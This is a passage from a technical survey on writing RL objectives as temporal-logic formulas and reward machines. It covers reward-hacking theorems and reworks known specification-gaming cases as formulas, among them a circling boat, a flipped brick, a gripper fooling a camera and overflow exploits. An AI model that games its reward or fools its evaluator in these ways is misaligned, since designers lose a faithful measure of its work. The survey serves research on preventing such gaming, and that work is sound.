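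The same paper describes a task in which some policies collected a stage reward instead of completing the task. A cart with a pole balanced on it had to visit region A on the left and then stay in region B on the right. The reward machine gave 1 point per step for keeping the pole up, 2 per step once the cart had reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some policies stayed on the left and earned about 800 points per episode, although going to B earned about 3,000. Because the rewards correctly favoured going to B, this was a failure of learning rather than specification gaming, but the 2 points per step helped cause it. The researchers added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps in a row. After that, all ten training runs reached about 3,000 points.

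### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Their condition for a stuck cart is a formula of signal temporal logic (STL), which works with measured quantities and time limits. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a function of the state x. Its operators can carry time intervals, so F[0,160] A means "reach A within 160 time units". The robustness of an STL formula, its margin of satisfaction or violation, follows from a few rules:

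| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| μ(x) ≥ 0 | The value of μ(x) |
| not φ | The robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | The minimum of the two |
| φ or ψ | The maximum of the two |
| always φ | The minimum over all times in the interval |
| eventually φ | The maximum over all times in the interval |

A specification might require a robot's speed to always stay within 0.2 of 1.0. The margin at each step is 0.2 − |speed − 1.0|, so speeds of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 give margins of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. "Always" takes the minimum, so the robustness is −0.1, which means the robot has broken the requirement by 0.1. If the speed had to be in that range only once, the formula would use "eventually", which takes the maximum, and the robustness would be 0.1.

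The minimum is awkward for training because it depends on a single reading. If the robot improves its first speed from 0.9 to 1.0, the robustness stays at −0.1. Methods that improve a policy by following the slope of the score therefore learn only from the worst moment. Many researchers replace the minimum with a smooth approximation, such as

min(m₁, …, mₙ) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βm₁) + … + e^(−βmₙ))

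where m₁ to mₙ are the margins and a larger β makes the approximation closer. For the three speeds it gives −0.124 with β at 10, and −0.100 with β at 100. At the lower setting, a small improvement in the worst reading raises the score by 79% of its size, and the same improvement in either of the others raises it by 11%, so every reading now has some effect. The approximation also contains a sum over time steps, which suits algorithms that maximise a sum of rewards. According to Li and colleagues, an earlier study used it to combine STL with Q-learning.

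Smoothing can change the sign of the robustness, though. If a requirement holds by a margin of 0.1 at each of three steps, "always" is true, but with β at 10 its smoothed score is about −0.01. The matching approximation of the maximum overestimates it. If an event misses its threshold by 0.05 at each of three steps, "eventually" is false, but its smoothed score is about +0.06, so an agent that trains on this score can earn a positive reward even though the event never happened. Auditors who rely on the sign therefore need to know whether the program smooths the robustness, and with what β.

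### The labelling function

Neither the formula nor the machine contains anything about squares, sensors or coordinates. Those details are in the labelling function, which for the grid world could be this short program:

```python
def label(now):
    true = set()
    if now.has_key:
        true.add("key")
    if now.door_open:
        true.add("door")
    if now.agent_pos == now.goal_pos:
        true.add("goal")
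    if now.on_lava:
        true.add("lava")
    return true
```

This is ordinary code, and it can be wrong in the same ways as reward code. On a physical robot, `has_key` might be the output of a neural network that looks at camera images. Nobody can check such a network by reading it, and an agent may learn to fool it.

Published labelling functions can contain mistakes even when the temporal formula matches its description. In one of Adalat and Belardinelli's tasks, a cart has to reach a goal position and stay there, without slipping backwards or forwards. The label is the cart's current position divided by the goal position, which is 2. At a position of 2.2 the label is 1.1, higher than at the goal. Labels in their logic should lie between 0 and 1, but even if the program caps this one at 1, a cart that overshoots gets the same label as one at the goal. Their yes-or-no label for a balanced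 pole is true whenever the angle is at most 0.209. The definition omits the absolute value, so a pole that has fallen to the negative side still counts as balanced.

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes a central region between −2 and 2, but no position satisfies both of the conditions that define it, x − 2 ≥ 0 and −(x + 2) ≥ 0. The policies often completed a task that requires returning to this region, so the error is probably in the paper, not the program.

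All these mistakes are in one-line definitions, so someone who checks only the temporal formula won't find them. A reader who checks the definitions can find them with a little arithmetic, which is much easier than finding the faulty line in Eureka's humanoid code, though the tasks are also simpler.

*Do It for HER* criticises labelling functions as hand-written black boxes that are prone to error and make formulas harder to interpret. It proposes to write the definitions inside the formula instead. For a warehouse robot, the proposition "the robot has reached the right box" becomes

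(x − xₒ)² + (y − yₒ)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (xₒ, yₒ) is the object's position, r is a distance, and i is the object's identification number. At each step, a general-purpose program known as an SMT solver works out whether the statement is true. Such first-order specifications put the definition of each proposition where an auditor can see it.

An auditor has to see the values of a formula's constants to know which task the formula describes. The user can set these constants in a separate file, while position and weight are readings from a simulator or a sensor. In the paper's parking example, a car has to visit two points without crossing an unsafe area, and the formula requires the car's x-coordinate to stay between x_min and x_max at all times. This is correct if the two constants mark the edges of the safe strip. If somebody entered the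 edges of the unsafe area instead, the same formula would require the car to stay inside that area.

### Making formal rewards denser

A reward for satisfying the whole formula is sparse. Robustness is more informative than a yes or no, but Li and colleagues could compute it only at the end of a trajectory. Meng and colleagues trained policies on robustness alone for the ten point-robot tasks, and these policies succeeded in 12% of attempts. Much recent work therefore tries to use the specification to compute a reward at every step.

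*Do It for HER* writes the formula's conditions in the same variables as the states, so the algorithm can treat the place where a failed attempt ended as if it had been the goal. This technique is called hindsight experience replay. Of the four methods tested, only the one that combined it with counterfactual experiences learned the hardest parking task.

Adalat and Belardinelli give each proposition a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Their version of LTLf uses the minimum for "and" and "always" and the maximum for "or" and "eventually", as STL does. A monitor, which is an automaton with a few stored numbers, updates the formula's value at each step and gives the agent that value as reward. If the agent violates a safety requirement, the monitor can withhold all further positive reward for the rest of the episode, so progress can't compensate for the violation.

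The researchers compared these graded rewards with yes-or-no rewards from similar formulas and with each environment's hand-written reward. They scored each reward by the average degree of task completion over all of training, so the score reflects learning speed as well as the final result. The graded reward scored higher than the yes-or-no reward in 11 of 12 environments, and the exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid world. The gain was largest on a task in which a two-link arm has to swing upwards, where the graded reward scored 95% and the yes-or-no reward scored 5%. The hand-written reward had the highest score in nine of the 12 environments, although it sometimes used information that the researchers had kept out of their formulas.

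Graded truth can also recreate the problem with the `near` line in the Python function, where the agent earns more by staying near the goal than by reaching it. Suppose "goal" has a value of 0.9 on the square next to the goal and 1 on the goal itself, and reaching the goal ends the episode. With 100 steps left and γ at 0.99, an agent that stops next to the goal collects 0.9 at every step, or about 57 points in total after discounting, while moving onto the goal earns 1 point. The agent therefore never satisfies the formula "eventually goal", even though the formula is correct.

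Time limits are harder to handle because the agent must track when things happened as well as whether they did. Bozkurt and colleagues built reward machines for STL that include clocks. In their main task, the agent had to visit a region on one side and then one on the other, returning to the centre within 30 steps of each visit and avoiding unsafe regions. Each visit can start another countdown, so the machine keeps a list of clocks, with room for 50 in the experiments. If the list is full, the machine discards any new clock and the agent loses the reward attached to it.

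The machine also has soft transitions. Near a boundary, it counts the agent as partly inside a region and partly outside, and divides its state accordingly. In five simulated environments, policies trained on these machines completed the full task in nearly all episodes. Policies trained on step-by-step robustness, with the history of past observations as input, did much worse. Replacing the soft transitions with sharp ones hardly changed the success rate, but the policies usually satisfied the formula by smaller margins.

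Meng and colleagues remove the uncertainty about time instead. For "reach A and reach B within 160 steps", their method picks specific times, such as step 35 for A and step 120 for B, and trains the policy to keep to that schedule. It tries many schedules and learns which are promising. The reward includes a term for being close to the current subgoal, gives 20 points for reaching it and another 20 for completing the task without a violation, and subtracts points for breaking a constraint (3 per step in most environments). With this reward, success on the ten point-robot tasks rose from 12% to 89%, with most of the gain coming from the closeness term.

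This is a weighted sum with hand-picked weights, the kind of reward that formulas were supposed to replace. Weights are needed partly because a formula can only be true or false. A trajectory that misses the last subgoal and one that hits an obstacle both make it false, so the formula doesn't rank them, but a reward given at every step has to. If the agent can reach its last subgoal in time only by breaking a constraint five steps before the end, it loses about 15 points in penalties and gains 20 for the subgoal, so it will break the constraint even if the designer would much rather it missed the subgoal.

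## What has been proved about gaming and about turning formulas into rewards

An agent may break a constraint to collect 20 points for a subgoal because of how the reward is weighted, and a designer could choose different weights. Several theorems hold for any choice of weights. Some concern the difference between the written objective and the intended one, and others concern the difference between a formula and the reward that a program derives from it.

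### When a written reward is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent trains on. J₁(π) is the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) is its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

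J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions, one that gives the agent's score and one that measures the outcome, are hackable if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the score but makes the outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the omission is harmless, because a set of rooms with a higher score is never worth less to the owner than a set with a lower score. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two rooms more.

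The omission that was harmless before can make the proxy rank a worse robot higher once robots can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, while another tosses a coin, cleans only the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. Under the proxy, the coin-tossing robot scores half a point on average and the kitchen robot scores nothing. Under the owner's true reward, the coin-tossing robot still averages half a point, but the kitchen robot scores a full point.

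Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every pair of reward functions is hackable, meaning that a change of policy can raise the return under one while lowering it under the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The proof relies on visit counts. Let F^π(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return is then a weighted sum of these counts:

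J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a)

Each policy is therefore a point in a space whose coordinates are visit counts, and its return is a linear function of its position. In two dimensions, policies with equal true return lie on parallel lines, as do policies with equal proxy return. If the two sets of lines run at different angles, they cross and form four wedges around each crossing. In one wedge, the proxy return is higher and the true return is lower than at the crossing. Some policy lies in that wedge because action probabilities can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, so stochastic policies fill the space around the crossing. The wedge is missing only if the lines coincide and both returns rise in the same direction, or if one of the returns is constant.

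The theorem still holds when we consider only policies whose proxy return is within any fixed margin of the best, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists for a finite list of policies, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed, that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. But a neural network whose action probabilities change continuously during training is not restricted to a finite list.

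*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the analysis to simulators. It calls a model of the environment exploitable if, under the same reward, one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Therefore, even a formula that states the task perfectly does not prevent exploitation of errors in the simulator's physics.

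The definition of hackability is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes would do badly on a dishwashing reward, and its existence is enough to make that reward hackable, even though no training run would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition because it considers only proxies that are reasonable to optimise. It is probably more useful to a designer, but it requires a base policy for comparison.

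### What the theorem means for a formula

The theorem covers rewards that depend only on the latest step, in environments with finitely many states. A formula about a time-limited episode can be expressed as such a reward if the state includes a clock and the automaton's state, and the program gives one point at the end of each episode that satisfies the formula. Without discounting, the expected return is then the probability of satisfying the formula. The theorem therefore applies to such formulas too.

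The problem is easy to picture as two overlapping circles inside a box. The box contains every trajectory that the environment allows. The left circle contains the trajectories that satisfy the formula, and the right circle contains those that the designer would accept. Suppose the designer of the key-and-door task forgot the lava and wrote only F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)):

| Region | Example |
|---|---|
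| Both circles | The agent takes the key, opens the door and walks around the lava to the goal |
| Left circle only | The agent does the same but walks across the lava |
| Right circle only | Somebody has left the door open, and the agent walks safely to the goal without the key |
| Neither circle | The agent runs out of time |

If all of a policy's trajectories fall inside the left circle but outside the overlap, the policy always fails even though it satisfies the formula. The reward doesn't steer the agent towards the overlap, because every trajectory in the left circle earns the same amount.

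Chance can make the problem worse, as it did for the cleaning robot. If both routes always succeeded, the formula would score them equally. But suppose the safe route is longer, and the agent runs out of time on it in 10% of episodes. The lava route then satisfies the formula in 100% of episodes and the safe route in only 90%, so training favours the lava route.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

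A designer who adds reward for partial progress can avoid one kind of gaming entirely. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied bonuses that come from a potential, a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. For a move from state s to state s′, the bonus is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If future reward is undiscounted, γ is 1. Suppose the agent then goes round a loop from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ back to s₀. Its bonuses add up to

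[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₂)] = 0

Every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is zero for a loop of any length. The agent loses whatever it gained by moving to a better state when it leaves that state.

With discounting, the same cancellation over n steps leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started, so the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return and can't change which policy is best. If episodes do end, the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end, or the leftover term will reward the agent for finishing in some states rather than others.

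In the key-and-door task, the potential could be 1 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. The `pickup` line of the Python function then becomes

```python
pickup = gamma * now.has_key - prev.has_key
```

with an adjustment for the last step. When γ is 1, the agent earns a point for taking the key and loses a point for dropping it, so the loop no longer pays. The `near` line, which rewarded waiting beside the goal, has a similar remedy. If the same closeness score served as a potential, waiting there would cost the agent a little.

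The same paper proves a converse, that any bonus without this form may make the best policy worse at the original task unless the designer knows more about the environment. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known faults in shaping to such bonuses. Free-form reward code has no general guarantee because it can add any number at any step, but a language model could write every bonus as a difference in potential. An auditor could check for that form without training anything. The shaping reward that Toro Icarte's group computes from a reward machine automatically has this form, with the value of each machine state as the potential.

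The guarantee covers only the shaping bonus. If the main reward does not penalize the lava, the same lava-crossing policy is best with or without shaping.

### Faithful and unfaithful conversions

*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) compares writing rewards by hand to programming in assembly language, and a formal specification to source code that a program compiles into rewards. An auditor who reads only the specification has to trust the compiler, and an influential early compiler had a fault.

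In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed turning a formula into a Rabin automaton, which marks some transitions as good and others as bad. A run satisfies the formula if it makes good transitions infinitely often and bad ones only finitely often. Some formulas need several pairs of good and bad sets, so the method used a separate reward function for each pair, rewarding good transitions and penalising bad ones. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if some policy could satisfy the formula with certainty, then one of these reward functions, with a large enough penalty, would lead to such a policy. Hahn, Perez and colleagues refuted this with two small grid worlds in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

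In one example, the agent may settle on either of two acceptable squares but must never enter a forbidden one. Its first move takes it to one of the acceptable squares at random, so it can satisfy the formula every time by staying there. But each reward function gives reward for only one of the two squares. An agent that lands on the other gets no reward for staying, so it moves again and risks entering the forbidden square. If both outcomes of a move are equally likely, the policy with the highest average reward satisfies the formula in only two-thirds of runs.

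The other grid world shows that a reward for each good transition can favor a policy that satisfies the formula less often. Suppose one policy always makes a good transition every ten steps. Another goes wrong at the start half the time and never makes any, but otherwise makes one at every step. At one point per good transition, the reliable policy averages 0.1 points per step and the unreliable policy 0.5. The formula requires only that good transitions never stop, so the reliable policy always satisfies it and the unreliable one does so half the time.

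Hahn and colleagues fixed the conversion by using an automaton with no bad transitions and changing the rule for giving rewards. After each good transition, the run stops with a small probability 1 − ζ, and the agent receives its reward only if the run stops this way. The agent no longer gains by making good transitions more often, as long as it keeps making them forever. They proved that, for every ζ above some threshold, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula.

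The threshold depends on the environment, and a designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities can't calculate it. In the researchers' own test, one path offered many good transitions at first and then none, while another offered none at first and then an endless supply. With low values of ζ, the learning algorithm rated the two paths equally, and its policy satisfied the formula half the time. The algorithm switched to the correct path only when ζ was close enough to 1.

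### Why discounting gets in the way

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a specification can be converted into rewards without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. It calls a conversion optimality-preserving if, whatever those probabilities are, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. It proves that no such conversion to discounted rewards exists for "eventually reach the goal" or "always stay safe".

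Discounting makes a late success worth less than an early one, but both satisfy the formula equally. Suppose the agent earns one point on reaching the goal, with γ at 0.99. A risky route reaches the goal after 10 steps in 90% of attempts and never in the rest, so it is worth about 0.81 points. A safe route always reaches the goal but takes 50 steps, so it is worth about 0.61. The agent takes the risky route, although the safe one is more likely to satisfy the formula. Raising γ fixes this example, but the same problem occurs in another environment where the safe route is slow enough. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so it applies to reward machines and to Python code with a memory.

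With a fixed time limit, discounting need not change the ranking of policies. If every episode lasts exactly 200 steps and the program rewards success only at the last step, discounting shrinks the reward for every success by the same factor. This conversion is faithful for any formula about such an episode, but its reward is sparse.

For tasks without a time limit, the long-run average reward per step is an alternative to a discounted sum. Alur and colleagues show that it works for reaching a goal and for staying safe. It fails for "b is true infinitely often" if the reward machine takes only the propositions as input, because one can always construct an environment in which b comes true so rarely that it barely affects the average. They left open whether a reward machine designed for the states and actions of a particular environment could do better.

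*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that a machine with memory can turn every LTL formula into a long-run average reward whose optimal policies are also optimal for the formula. The machine's memory is essential. In the paper's example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A reward without memory gives the same amount for staying away from the station whether or not the car has already been there. One visit doesn't affect the long-run average, so a car that never visits scores as well as one that visits once. A machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, avoids this by rewarding the car only while it has made exactly one visit.

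### What an agent can learn from a formula

A faithful reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the right policy in a reasonable time. A standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is that, with high probability, its policy will be close to the best one after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and the required accuracy. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an algorithm with this guarantee exists for an LTL formula only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true.

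Their argument uses two environments that look identical at first. In each, the agent starts in the same state and has two actions. One action eventually leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, but both usually leave the agent where it is and move it only with a small probability p. The environments differ in which action is the right one. Until the agent has moved at least once, it can only guess. After N attempts, the probability that it has moved is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is about 10% for 1,000 attempts when p is one in 10,000. To be wrong with probability at most δ, an algorithm needs at least

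N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. With δ at 0.1, that is about 1,600 samples when p is one in 1,000, and about 161,000 when p is one in 100,000. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of samples is enough for every environment. When Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms while lowering p, the number of samples needed rose steeply.

Discounted rewards avoid this limit because the reward for a goal that takes 100,000 steps to reach is discounted to almost nothing, so the agent loses very little by ignoring it. Discounting therefore makes learning guarantees possible, but for much the same reason it prevents formulas from being converted faithfully into rewards.

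The limit matters less in simulated control than its generality suggests. The key-and-door formula is always decided by the end of a 200-step episode, and Yang and colleagues prove that algorithms with the guarantee exist for such tasks. They also point to algorithms that require the user to supply a minimum transition probability. Tasks that continue indefinitely, such as keeping a robot balanced for as long as it runs, remain a problem. The 2024 paper on LTL translation proves that an algorithm can asymptotically approach the best policy for any LTL formula, but without a bound on how long that will take.

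### What each kind of objective can express

Some preferences are impossible to state in a given form, however carefully the designer writes. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Three of them are relevant here:

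| Objective | A ranking it can't always produce |
|---|---|
| Discounted rewards, including reward machines | One in which a tiny change in the policy causes a sudden drop in value |
| The probability of satisfying an LTL formula | One that puts three fixed behaviours in strict order |
| Long-run average reward | One that depends on differences early in the run |

If an agent runs forever with a fixed, nonzero chance of touching lava at each step, it will eventually touch lava, however small that chance is. The probability of satisfying the formula "never touch lava" therefore drops from one to zero as soon as the chance rises above zero. A discounted penalty, by contrast, grows only gradually with the chance.

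The limit on formulas is more serious for ordinary tasks. In a deterministic environment, a policy without randomness satisfies a formula with probability one or zero. If one such policy succeeds safely, another times out and a third walks across lava, at least two of them must tie, because there are only two possible scores. Reward code and reward machines can rank all three.

Neither form can express a threshold such as "reach the goal in at least half of all episodes, with no credit for doing better". Subramani and colleagues prove that no way of scoring individual trajectories produces this ranking of policies when the agent maximises its average score. A designer who wants to cap the crash rate, for example, would need to state the cap as a separate constraint on training. The comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state alone, and the researchers say that not all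 of its results carry over to policies with memory.

### How sums bring trade-offs back

Robustness protects against trade-offs between requirements because it scores "and" as the minimum of their margins. But reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so this protection is easily lost when a program converts robustness into a reward for each step.

Suppose policy A satisfies one requirement by 0.9 and violates another by 0.3, while policy B satisfies both by 0.1. The minimum score is −0.3 for A and +0.1 for B, and A's negative minimum correctly shows a violation. The sum is +0.6 for A and only +0.2 for B, so an agent that maximises the sum chooses A, which violates a requirement.

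A larger weight on the second requirement can correct the ranking, but no weight is certain to be enough unless the designer knows how large the margins can get. With a weight of w, the violating policy scores 0.9 − 0.3w and the other policy scores 0.1 + 0.1w, so any weight above 2 ranks them correctly. If the violating policy could satisfy the first requirement by 2.9 instead of 0.9, the weight would have to exceed 7.

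The same thing happens with a single requirement over time. Suppose the margins of "always stay in the lane" are +0.9 and −0.3 at two successive steps. The car has left its lane at the second step, so the formula is false, but a program that gives the margin as the reward at each step still gives the car a total of +0.6.

The program can reward the agent at every step without changing the total. To do this, it keeps a record of the lowest margin so far and gives the agent the change in that record as its reward. In the lane example, the reward is 0.9 at the first step and −1.2 at the second, for a total of −0.3. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, as in potential-based shaping, but here the cancellation is exact only without discounting. The policy also has to observe the lowest margin so far, since its future rewards depend on it.

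Kantaros and Wang (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, write that designers usually have to choose between sparse rewards with a proven link to the formula and extra rewards for intermediate steps, which may break that link. Their method leaves the reward unchanged and affects how fast the agent learns by changing how it explores. When the agent tries something new, it sometimes picks an action likely to bring the automaton closer to an accepting state.

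None of these theorems predicts how often gaming occurs in practice. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking, and they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who trained agents on deliberately imperfect rewards in nine settings and found hacking in five. The theorems also don't establish whether a language model is more likely to leave out the lava when it writes Python or when it writes a formula, or which would make the omission easier for a reader to notice.

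## Known cases of specification gaming in simulated control, rewritten as code and as formulas

By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 published cases in which an agent scored highly by unintended means. Some of the original reports describe the reward in enough detail to rewrite the objective as a formula or a reward machine and work out whether the same behavior would still score highly.

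### Going round in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players score by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

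This reward takes one line of code, which multiplies the number of targets hit at the latest step by their value. A reward machine with a single state that rewards every hit has the same fault. If the machine instead moves to a new state at each target and gives a reward only on that transition, the three targets in the lagoon each give a reward once, and the boat has to go elsewhere for more points. A machine for 20 targets in a fixed order needs 21 states. If the boat may hit them in any order, the machine needs a state for every possible subset of targets, or more than a million states. Reward code could do the same with one variable that stores the targets already hit, as long as the policy can observe it.

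A boat that has collected every target once still gains no reward by finishing. The formula F finish ("eventually finish") requires it to finish, so circling alone can't satisfy it. But a designer who thought of that formula could equally have written code that gives reward only at the finish line. Using logic might have helped indirectly, because the researchers would have had to state their own objective instead of adopting the game's score.

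In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. A lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* quotes their account of the first experiments, in which the agent earned reward for driving towards the goal and lost nothing for driving away from it, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In a smaller version of the problem from the lecture, the agent loses one point for every step, earns three extra for a step in the right direction, and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A step forward and a step back together earn one point, so an agent that keeps going back and forth eventually earns more than one that reaches the goal.

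Here the designers had the right goal but made a mistake in turning it into a reward. Circling doesn't satisfy F goal ("eventually reach the goal"), but a reward for F goal alone would be very sparse. A program can make it denser by using the robustness of "eventually be within five metres of the goal", which depends only on the closest approach so far, and rewarding the agent whenever the bicycle gets closer than before. A bicycle that starts 1,000 metres away and circles to within 960 metres earns 40 points on the first lap and nothing on later ones. Potential-based shaping, written in ordinary code, would also have stopped the circling. But a program that rewarded every move towards the goal and ignored every move away would reproduce the 1998 fault, even if the formula were correct.

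### The wrong quantity

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. At each step, the arm could earn 0.125 points for having its fingers around the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least three centimetres above the table, and 1 for a finished stack. According to the paper, this height "is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". While the researchers were still designing the reward, one agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program measured the height at the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues report that the program measured the height of the bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down.

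A formula over the same quantity, F(bottom_height ≥ h), is true as soon as the brick is upside down, if the brick is at least h tall. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a fuller specification that also requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. This can be written as a conjunction in logic or as an `if` statement with the same conditions in Python.

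Even with the wrong height, a reward machine would have limited the reward for flipping the brick. Suppose it gives 0.25 once, when the labelling function first indicates a grasp, and 1 when the bricks are stacked. An agent that flips the brick then gets 0.25 in total, instead of 0.25 at every remaining step, and has to stack the bricks to get any more.

Giving the grasping reward only once would also have helped with another problem that Popov and colleagues report. Some agents held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With 100 steps left and no discounting, holding the brick earns 25 points, while stacking it earns 90, even if ten steps go by without any reward. The agents had therefore failed to learn the best policy rather than gamed the reward. If the machine had already given the grasping reward, the agents would have lost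 no reward by letting go.

Several of the best-known cases come from digital evolution, in which a program mutates copies of candidate designs and breeds from those with the highest fitness score. The fitness function serves as a reward function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Karl Sims tried to evolve walking creatures in 1994. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over instead of walking, and some somersaulted to keep moving.

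Falling can score higher than walking when the reward is average speed. Suppose a creature falls at five metres per second for two seconds, then lies still for the rest of a ten-second trial. Its average speed is one metre per second, which beats a creature that walks steadily at 0.8. A formula about average speed has the same fault, and so does "eventually be five metres from the start" if the creature is tall enough. But it is just as easy to write a signal temporal logic condition that requires speed to be "always at least 0.5 from the third second to the tenth". The falling creature violates this condition by 0.5 and the walker satisfies it by 0.3, because a fast start can't make up for lying still afterwards. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before he began measuring, which works equally well in code.

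Changing the formula does not always prevent gaming. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well as tall towers that never moved. He then measured how high the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. They scored almost ten times better without jumping.

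The formula F(foot_height ≥ h) would reward the same somersault. A third attempt might require every block to be off the ground at once, but a tall enough creature could probably satisfy that too, by swinging its foot up while its head was still falling. The difficulty is defining a jump, and using a language with exact semantics doesn't provide that definition.

### Fooled cameras and faulty physics

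OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which people watch pairs of short clips and choose the better one, and a program learns a reward function from their choices. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that the gripper only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

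Nobody had written this reward in Python or in logic, but either version would have the same fault. If a labelling function uses the same camera image to decide whether "grasped" is true, then F grasped is true when the gripper blocks the view. In a simulator, both the labelling function and reward code could read the contact forces at the fingers instead, which would stop the exploit in either language.

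Errors in simulated physics are even harder to exclude. Some of the swimming creatures that Sims evolved twitched small body parts very quickly, which made numerical errors accumulate and propelled them at impossible speeds. In later work by Cheney and colleagues on soft robots, the simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Creatures evolved to have only a few cells, sank into the ground between time steps, and were moved along by the force the simulator applied to push them out. All these creatures would have satisfied a formula that required a certain distance or speed.

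In 1997 Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brings an aircraft to a stop when it lands on a carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft and pilot. The evolutionary search quickly found controllers that applied a force so large that the stored number overflowed to zero. Under a typical safety formula, "the force always stays below the limit", that zero would have counted as a safe landing with the largest possible margin.

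### Would the exploits survive?

The table sets out this analysis case by case. Its verdicts come from reasoning about the published descriptions, not from experiments.

| Case | Kind of error | Formal version that the exploit satisfies | Formal version that should stop it | The same repair in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat circling for points | Content (conversion, if the points were only meant as shaping) | A one-state machine that pays for every hit | F finish | Pay only at the finishing line |
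| Bicycle riding in circles | Conversion | F goal, with reward for every approach | F goal, with reward only for a new closest distance | Charge for moving away |
| Flipped brick | Measurement | F grasped, with height taken at the bottom face | F stacked, with conditions on both faces | Test the same conditions |
| Creatures that fall over | Content | F(distance ≥ 5) | Speed always at least 0.5 from the third second | Use the minimum speed, not the average |
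| Creatures that somersault instead of jumping | Content | F(foot_height ≥ h) | None of those above | None of those above |
| Gripper in front of the camera | Measurement | F grasped, judged from the same image | F grasped, judged from contact forces | Read the same forces |
| Soft robots drifting on a physics error | Content (a false assumption about the simulator) | F(distance ≥ 10) | None until somebody corrects the simulator | None until then |
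| Aircraft brake with numerical overflow | Measurement | Force always below the limit | The same formula, once the force is right | The same limit, once the force is right |

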